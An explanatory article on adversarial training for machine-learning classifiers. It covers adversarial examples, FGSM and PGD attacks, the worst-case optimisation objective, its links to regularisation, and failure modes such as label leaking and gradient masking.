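# Adversarial training as robust optimisation: how it is done, what it costs and where it fails

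## What adversarial examples are and why models are trained on them

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning models harder to fool. While the model trains, an algorithm searches for small changes to each input that cause mistakes, and the model then learns from the changed inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, after finding in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify an image. They have since applied it to text, tabular data and language models.

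### Ordinary training

An image classifier takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Its output also depends on its weights, θ, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the classifier is on an image x with correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

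Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over pairs of images and labels. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A training program computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

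Nearly the same calculation gives a second gradient, with respect to the input. It measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became a little brighter while the weights stayed fixed. Ordinary training doesn't need this gradient, but an attacker can use it to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel to make the model more wrong.

Minimising average loss does not prevent this. An average over natural photographs gives almost no weight to images that no camera would produce, so a model can have a low average loss and still misclassify images that are nearly identical to photographs it classifies correctly.

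### A panda that becomes a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and shifted every pixel value by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

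Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the picture with one of a different object, such as a gibbon. The perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make, and epsilon (ε) is its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of n. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, with weights of equal size, the deliberate change is about 55 times as effective as a typical random one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that their building blocks are close enough to linear for the same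 thing to happen. This is probably only part of the explanation, because *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also reports harmful changes that point against the gradient, which a purely linear account would not predict.

Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world. Lecture notes from MIT cite adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and 3D-printed objects that classifiers misclassify from many angles.

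### Discovery and the first cheap defence

Spam filters and malware detectors had faced deliberate evasion for years before adversarial images became a concern. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding between five and ten was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates malicious files from harmless ones with a flat boundary.

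Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same experiment because their gradients were close to zero over large regions, which stalled the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made each file more like harmless ones, the attack worked on the networks too. They mentioned adding the generated attacks to the training set as one possible remedy.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled every altered image in one set as an ostrich. Given the PDF work, it seems fairer to credit them with discovering how small the change could be, though they are usually credited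 with discovering adversarial examples themselves, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

They also checked that noise alone could not explain the result. They added so much random noise to MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero.

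Szegedy and colleagues were already training on such examples. They mixed a pool of them into the MNIST training data and continuously replaced part of the pool with newly generated ones. A small network's test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they give. They did not report how the network performed under a new attack. Generating each example also required a separate, slow optimisation.

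The panda paper introduced a faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the current version of the network at every training step. They gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on the attacked ones. Adversarial training reduced the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. The error on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 91%, which shows that the gain came from altering the training digits in the worst direction for the network, rather than from altering them at all.

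The 17.9% error rate needs some caution because it was measured under the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was 81.4%.

### A fixed batch or fresh attacks

A simpler way to use adversarial examples, which needs no change to the training program, is to train a model, attack it once, add the successful attacks to the data with their correct labels, and train again. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) calls this offline augmentation. In the online version, the program generates new examples against the current weights at every step, and these make up half of each batch.

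They compared the two on text classifiers, with an attacker who could replace up to a tenth of the words with synonyms. The datasets were single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (BoolQ) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). The table gives the percentage of test examples that each model still got right under attack, and the training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training.

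| Training data | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB | Time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 1× |
| Plus a fixed batch of attacks | 84.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 60× |
| Plus 8 random synonym variants per text | 83.3 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 8× |
| Fresh attacks at every step | 85.3 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 271× |

On the short SST-2 sentences, the fixed batch captures most of the available gain. On the long IMDB reviews, it captures about a third, and random synonyms do better with a fraction of the computation. Much of this difference is probably due to the size of the perturbation set. An SST-2 sentence has about 28 permitted variants on average, so a few examples can cover a good share of them, whereas an IMDB review has around 10⁶⁴.

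Training on a fixed batch can also be worse than no defence. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained small models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with an attacker who could alter six numerical fields. To make the fixed batch, they attacked an ordinary model and produced ten altered copies of the data. They trained a new model on the copies and the originals together, then ran a fresh attack against it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 4.45%. Under attack, an ordinary network scored 62.75%, and one trained on fresh attacks scored 74.20%. On unaltered records the fixed-batch network scored 78.61%, slightly above the other two, so testing on those records alone would not have revealed the weakness.

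The gap is very large, but the study is small, with three training runs per method and only averages reported for the fixed batch. Rivas and Frank do not explain why the result is so much worse than with ordinary training. One plausible mechanism is that the old attack pushes high earners' records one way and low earners' records the other, so the direction of the push reveals the label. A model can learn to predict the label from that direction, which a new attacker can then easily forge.

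The more general problem is that an adversarial example is specific to a particular set of weights, since it is an input where that model's loss is high. Training changes the weights to lower the loss there, which also changes the gradient with respect to the input, so the next search finds a different input. If the batch of adversarial examples is fixed, the model learns those examples but never trains on the new ones that arise as its weights change. Generating fresh examples throughout training supplies the new ones, but requires a search at every step.

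### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what the attacker knows

Two numbers describe the result of adversarial training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack. True robust accuracy would count only the inputs that the model gets right under every change in the perturbation set, but there are far too many changes to try. An attack finds only some of the failures, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as Ivgi and Berant point out.

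Most of the measurements come from a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format but 100 classes, so each class has only 600 images. ImageNet's photographs are much larger, and adversarial training on them takes far more computation.

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against an attacker who could shift each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps, and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy fell because the attacks searched better, not because the network changed, so a robust accuracy means little without the name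 of the attack and the size of ε.

It also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the weights and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box attack the weights are hidden. Some black-box attackers send the model many queries and work from its replies, which may be full probability scores or just the final label. Others train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) treats this second method, called a transfer attack, as a separate category from query-based attacks.

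Attacks transfer between models because different models tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. At the attack's original strength, the second network misclassified only 5.9% of the altered digits. When the changes were made about half again as large, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on just 100 PDF files, which they labelled by querying the target detector. Attacks made using the substitute worked almost as well as those made with full knowledge of the target.

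The choice of substitute model makes a big difference. Under seven-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy when the attacker had its weights. It kept 64.2% when the attacks came from a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0%, slightly below its clean accuracy, when they came from an undefended copy. Someone who tested it only with the undefended copy would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Researchers therefore usually report white-box figures. An attacker who has the weights can also run every black-box attack, and weights that are secret today may leak.

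## The goal as a worst-case optimisation problem

Generating fresh attacks at every step is a procedure, and it doesn't say what the finished model should be like. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal down as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The weights θ, the loss L, the image x and its label y mean the same as in ordinary training. 𝒟 is the distribution that images and labels come from. Nobody can observe all of it, so in practice the average is taken over a training set. The change δ has one number per pixel value, x + δ is the altered image, and 𝒮 is the perturbation set. For each image, the bracket gives the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, and the average of these losses over images is the worst-case loss. Without the "max", the formula would be the ordinary training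 objective.

The inner maximisation is an attack on a single image, and the outer minimisation is training against those attacks. Because the adversary picks δ after the weights are fixed, and separately for each image, the formula describes a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power. FGSM and PGD both approximate the inner maximisation. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training could be seen as minimising the worst-case error, but Mądry and colleagues started from the formula and judged attacks and defences by how well they solved it.

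### Wald and robust optimisation

The form is much older than neural networks. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers a statistician who must choose a decision rule without knowing which distribution the data come from. In one of his examples, an inspector tests a sample from a factory lot and then accepts or rejects the whole lot, without knowing what share of it is defective. Each rule has a risk, or expected loss, that depends on the true distribution. A minimax rule minimises the highest risk over all the possible distributions. Wald thought this reasonable when the statistician has no prior probabilities, and showed that the problem can be read as a two-player game in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

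Wald's maximum is over distributions, whereas Mądry and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and take a maximum for every input.

Robust optimisation applies similar reasoning to planning and engineering problems. Textbooks usually assume that all the numbers in a problem are known exactly. Borchers (2009), in a review of the field's standard book, explains that if the numbers are slightly off, the solution that looked best can be far from the best, or impossible to carry out. That book, *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), covers problems where the unknown numbers may lie anywhere in an "uncertainty set", and methods for finding solutions with guarantees over the whole set. The perturbation set 𝒮 is an uncertainty set for the pixels. Robust optimisation also involves modelling the problem so that a computer can solve it efficiently, which is mostly not possible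 with deep networks.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The set should contain the changes an attacker might make, but none that alter the correct label. No formula describes "looks the same to a person", so researchers use a norm, which measures the size of a change, and allow every change whose norm is at most ε. The three common norms permit quite different attacks. The table uses CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, each scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully bright).

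| Norm | What ε limits | Common ε | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one value | 8/255 | 8 brightness levels |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | About 2.3 levels |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | 12 | About 1 level |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel value, but only slightly. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5 could change a single value by half the brightness range, and an ℓ1 attacker with ε = 12 could switch twelve values from fully dark to fully bright. None of these three sets of allowed changes contains another, so robustness in one norm doesn't guarantee robustness in the others.

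For ℓ∞, Goodfellow and colleagues give a principled reason for a very small ε. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Choosing a larger value is a matter of judgement. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after every pixel changes by 0.25, the value Goodfellow and colleagues used. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. On ImageNet, 4/255 is common.

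The formula assumes that no perturbation in 𝒮 changes the correct label, because y stays fixed while x changes. If 𝒮 is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the objective penalises the model for correctly calling the result an 8. An ε of 8/255 satisfies this assumption for most CIFAR-10 images, but not all. With an ε of 0.5 or more, an ℓ∞ attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. A norm bound also excludes many changes that keep the label the same, such as a small rotation, and the objective offers no protection against those.

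### A linear classifier, solved exactly

For a linear classifier, we can work out the inner maximum by hand. Suppose the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Adding a constant term would not affect what follows. The margin is y(w·x), where y is the true label. It is positive when the prediction is right, and the usual losses fall as it grows, so the change to x that most increases the loss is the one that most reduces the margin.

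Changing pixel i by δᵢ adds y·wᵢ·δᵢ to the margin. Under an ℓ∞ limit the adversary can set each pixel independently, and the most harmful choice is a full step of ε against the sign of y·wᵢ, which costs ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the pixels gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) gives the input x = (0.5, 0.2), with label y = +1, a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The absolute weights sum to 3, so changing each coordinate by up to ε lowers the margin by at most 3ε. At ε = 0.1 the worst input is (0.4, 0.3), with a margin of 0.5, so the classifier is still right. At ε = 0.3 the worst input is (0.2, 0.5), with a margin of −0.1, so the classifier is wrong. The worst-case prediction flips once ε passes 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

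An ε of 0.3 is a big change to a photograph, but with only two pixels, an attacker limited to 8/255 could lower the margin by just 0.09. If the classifier instead has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, each pixel matters far less, but the worst-case shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, enough to overturn the same margin of 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect on real digits with logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under the exact worst-case change with ε = 0.25.

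The same reasoning works for other norms. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the ℓ∞ formula from the "dual norm" of the weights, which is the most that a change of size 1 can shift the score. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) lists the pairs that matter in practice, where ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other and ℓ2 is dual to itself. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.3, an ℓ2 attacker can lower the margin only to 0.13 and an ℓ1 attacker only to 0.20.

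### Robustness as regularisation

Statisticians will recognise the term ε∑|wᵢ|. Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss, to stop a model from fitting noise, and the sum of absolute weights is one of the standard penalties. The two are close but not the same. For logistic regression, the worst-case loss on one example is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| - y\,(w\cdot x)\big)\Big)$$

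Here the weight term sits inside the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside it and stays the same however good the predictions are. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with the ε term also multiplied by y, which is right only for y = +1.) With the 3,072 weights above, the term raises the loss by about 0.0005 on an example that the model gets right with a margin of 8, and by nearly the full 0.96 on one that it gets wrong by the same margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the difference geometrically for linear models, where adversarial training moves the data relative to the loss, while weight decay, a common form of regularisation, rescales the loss.

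Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks successfully against attacks with ε = 0.25. When they instead penalised the absolute values of the first layer's weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data. They argue that the penalty overestimates what an attacker can do. With several classes, a single change to the input usually can't be the worst for every class's weights at once, and the overestimate grows with several layers.

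For support vector machines there is an exact equivalence, but with a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give the adversary one budget, c, to share among all the training examples. They use the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero once the margin exceeds 1. If no flat boundary separates the training data, they prove that minimising the worst-case total loss is the same problem as minimising

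$$c\,\|w\| + \sum_i \max\big(1-y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big)$$

which is a standard regularised support vector machine. Here b is the constant term and ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that limits the changes.

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by a distance s lowers its margin by at most s‖w‖. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖. When the data are not separable, at least one example is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. Using the entire budget on that example can therefore add the full c‖w‖.

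Adversarial training gives every example its own budget instead. With m examples and a budget of c each, the changes can total mc, and Xu and colleagues consider the result overly conservative. They note that when the disturbance is neutral noise, the ordinary regularised machine often does better than one trained with separate budgets. Their objection is fair for noisy data but weaker for a deliberate attacker, who can alter every input submitted without having to split one budget between them.

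*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives a similar result, also for linear classifiers. If a flat boundary can separate the data, the boundary farthest from its nearest training point tolerates the largest ε. Support vector machines were designed to find this boundary.

In linear regression, where the model predicts a number, the adversary adds ε times the dual norm of the weights to each absolute error before squaring. Squaring the sum produces a term that multiplies the error by the weight norm, so the objective doesn't split into a loss plus a penalty, as *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) emphasises. The solutions can still resemble those of penalised regression. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) finds that ℓ∞ training sets many weights to exactly zero, much like the lasso,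 which penalises absolute weights. ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression, which penalises squared weights.

When a model has more weights than data points, many choices of weights fit the data perfectly. The surprise in the title is that adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest weights for every ε below some threshold. Lasso and ridge approach that solution only as their penalties shrink to zero.

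### What a low worst-case loss would guarantee

Mądry and colleagues stress that if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed attack can fool the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. When a model mislabels an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the model labels every allowed version of that image correctly. If the average worst-case loss is 0.069, allowed attacks can fool the model on at most 10% of inputs.

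This depends on finding the true maximum, which an attack may miss. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.3, the attacker can raise or lower each pixel by the full 0.3, which gives four combinations. Three of them leave margins of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.5, and the fourth gives −0.1. Someone who tried only the first three would wrongly call the input safe. With 3,072 pixel values there are about 10⁹²⁵ such combinations, and in a deep network the worst change may not be one of them.

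*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, divides methods for solving the inner maximisation into three groups. Gradient-based search gives a lower bound on the maximum. Convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound by replacing the network with a simpler problem in which the adversary has more freedom. Combinatorial methods give the exact value. A guarantee requires an upper bound or the exact value, so most adversarial training, which uses gradient search, does not provide one.

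Published results show how far a lower bound can be from the true value. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using only FGSM as the attack. An attacker can already turn every image grey at ε = 0.5, so the figure reflects a weak attack rather than a strong model. Testing with PGD also made their own MNIST network, which was trained for ℓ∞, look too robust to ℓ2 changes. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, where the changes are big enough to alter the digit itself, but an attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile.

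Better algorithms can narrow this gap but probably can't close it in general. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the standard units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The outer problem is no easier. Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) review min-max problems of this kind in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* and report that no tool for solving them is widely accepted.

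### An adversary that shifts the whole distribution

Sinha and colleagues recover part of the guarantee by changing the adversary. Theirs replaces the data distribution 𝒟 with a nearby distribution P, which brings the problem back to something like Wald's:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\,W(P,\mathcal{D})\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. The cost of moving an image is usually the square of the distance moved, and the cost of changing its label is infinite, so labels stay fixed. Because ρ limits only the average cost, the adversary can move some images less and others further, as in the support vector machine result. With ρ = 0.25, it could move every image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, or move a quarter of them by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The adversary with a separate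 limit for each image is a special case, so protection against the distributional adversary also protects against it.

This problem is also intractable for an arbitrary budget. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a price, γ, and let the adversary move each image as far as it finds worthwhile:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\max_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\big]$$

If the loss rose at a steady rate g in some direction, the adversary would move g/(2γ) in that direction and stop, because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the loss. Real losses are curved, but if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty always curves more sharply than the loss, so the expression in brackets has a single peak that simple gradient ascent will reach. ReLUs break the smoothness condition because they have a sharp corner at zero, so Sinha and colleagues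 use a rounded alternative, the ELU.

Because the search now reaches the true maximum, it gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss within budget ρ, which is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ for any penalty γ. This bound holds for the data at hand. Extending it to all of 𝒟 adds a sampling-error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large to be useful where security is critical. They suggest computing the bound directly on test examples instead.

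Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as other adversarial methods take. On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images at the chosen penalty. The resulting network kept at least 99% clean accuracy and resisted PGD attacks better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD.

However, the guarantee covers only small changes. Allowing larger changes means lowering the penalty on them, and below a certain penalty the objective has several peaks instead of one. Gradient ascent can then stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so the method is as much a heuristic as PGD training. In tests against large changes, it did worse than competing methods.

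## Generating the attacks during training

Most adversarial training looks for the worst change with a short gradient search, which is not guaranteed to find it. The search runs on every attacked image in every batch, so it has to be fast. But if it is too weak, training can produce a network that resists this search but fails against a stronger one. This happened in the first large experiments, and it is the main reason researchers moved from one-step attacks to PGD.

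### FGSM

FGSM treats the loss as though it were linear in the pixel values. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ per pixel value. For a small change δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

With an ℓ∞ limit, this is the same problem as with the linear classifier, and the answer is again a full step of ε for every pixel value, here in the direction of gᵢ's sign:

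$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

As a procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original image.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Add ε to a pixel value where the sign is positive, and subtract ε where it is negative.
4. Clip the result to valid pixel values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 255 becomes 255.

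The size of gᵢ doesn't matter, because moving one pixel doesn't limit how far the others can move. The result is exact for a linear model, but a deep network's gradient describes the loss only very near the original image, and the loss may behave quite differently eight brightness levels away.

### PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

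Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. (The name says "descent" because optimisation textbooks minimise things. The attack descends on the negative of the loss, so it climbs the loss.) With an ℓ∞ limit the steps are:

1. Add a random offset between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
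2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image, and keep the signs.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: reset any offset above ε to ε, and any offset below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip to valid pixel values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then train on the final image with its correct label.

Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The random start puts it at an offset of +3, and the gradient is positive at each step. The offset goes from 3 to 5, 7 and then 9, which is outside the limit, so the projection brings it back to 8, a brightness of 128. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel remains at 8, and if it turns negative, the next step takes the pixel to 6. A pixel with an original brightness of 250 would stop at +5, because the maximum brightness is 255.

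An ℓ2 limit applies to the change across all pixels together, rather than to each pixel separately. For this limit, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign. If the total change becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it back to length ε.

### How many steps, and how long

A pixel's offset can lie anywhere in a range of width 2ε, so an attack's steps must add up to at least 2ε to cross the whole range. For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of 2, which add up to 14, slightly less than the full range of 16. Even so, seven in eight random starts are close enough to reach a given end. For some of their tests, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. These add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to reach the boundary from any starting point and then search along it.

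Long steps cause a different problem because they can overshoot the point of highest loss. If the loss is highest at an offset of 6, a pixel at 5 with a step size of 2 moves to 7, then back to 5, and never reaches 6. One remedy is to shrink the steps as the search goes on. APGD, a version of PGD that does this, succeeded more often than earlier attacks, according to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022).

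Each attack step requires one more gradient computation. Seven-step training therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, including the gradient for the weights, so there is a strong incentive to use fewer steps. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives some idea of how few are enough. It reports how far the loss around each image departed from the linear approximation that FGSM relies on, for CIFAR-10 networks trained with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD. The departure was of the order of 10 with one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 with four or more. The history of FGSM training shows what goes wrong when training uses very few steps.

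### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to use adversarial training on ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on 50 machines, replacing half of the images in each batch with one-step attacks on the current network. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 brightness levels for each image, because a network trained at one ε became robust only at that ε.

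When trained on FGSM attacks, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked by FGSM at ε = 8. The attack had made the images easier to classify, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the resulting change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. A similar shortcut may explain the poor result of the fixed batch on census records.

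Their evidence for this explanation is that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. They switched to an attack that steps towards the label the network thinks least likely, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x-\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

Accuracy was then higher on clean images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (73.4% at ε = 8), as expected. The leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network from the panda paper, they found leaking there too, but on only 79 of 10,000 digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

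The least-likely-label version protected against the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against an iterative form of the same attack. At ε = 16, it raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Under the iterative attack, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

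They were reassured that iterative attacks transferred badly. Only 13% of the images that fooled one Inception network also fooled a second, compared with 56% for FGSM. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to use one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can reach a low loss on one-step attacks in two ways. The intended way is for no allowed change to an image to cause a high loss. The other is gradient masking, in which harmful changes still exist, but the loss surface becomes so sharply curved near each training image that the gradient there no longer leads to them.

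In an invented example with one pixel, the loss on the unaltered image is 0.5. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss dips to 0.4 at an offset of +1 and then climbs steadily to 2.5 at +8. As the pixel gets darker, the loss rises to 0.6 at −1 and then falls to 0.1 at −8. At the original image, the slope of the loss is upward in the darker direction, so FGSM moves straight to the limit at −8, where the loss is 0.1. PGD with a random start at +3 begins past the dip, so it moves through +5 and +7 to the limit at +8, where the loss is 2.5.

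The training program computes its loss on the altered images that the attack returns. Here FGSM finds an image with a loss of only 0.1, so training changes the weights little, although the worst-case loss is 2.5. The weights determine both how the network classifies altered images and the gradient that the attack follows. Gradient descent on the weights can therefore lower the loss either by improving the classification or by making the gradient less useful to the attack, and the second may be easier.

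Tramèr and colleagues compared the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the ImageNet experiment with an ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of images each network got wrong. Every attack used ε = 16/256 and targeted the least likely label.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8 | 36.3 |
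| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| A random step of ε/2, then a gradient step of ε/2 | 80.0 | 64.8 |

Attacks on the ordinary network work much better with its own gradient than with one borrowed from another network, as expected. The trained network is more vulnerable to the borrowed gradient, so an attacker with less information does more damage. In the last two rows, replacing the first gradient step with a random one made the attack on the trained network stronger, which means that the network's gradient at the original image was a worse first step than a random direction.

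The gradient's average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so it had not become small as it had in the neural networks that detected malicious PDFs. But the one-step attack now reached only about 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, down from 19%.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to repair one-step training on MNIST by adding the random step to the training attack. The network got over 90% of digits right under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Later researchers made one-step training with a random start work much better, though it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

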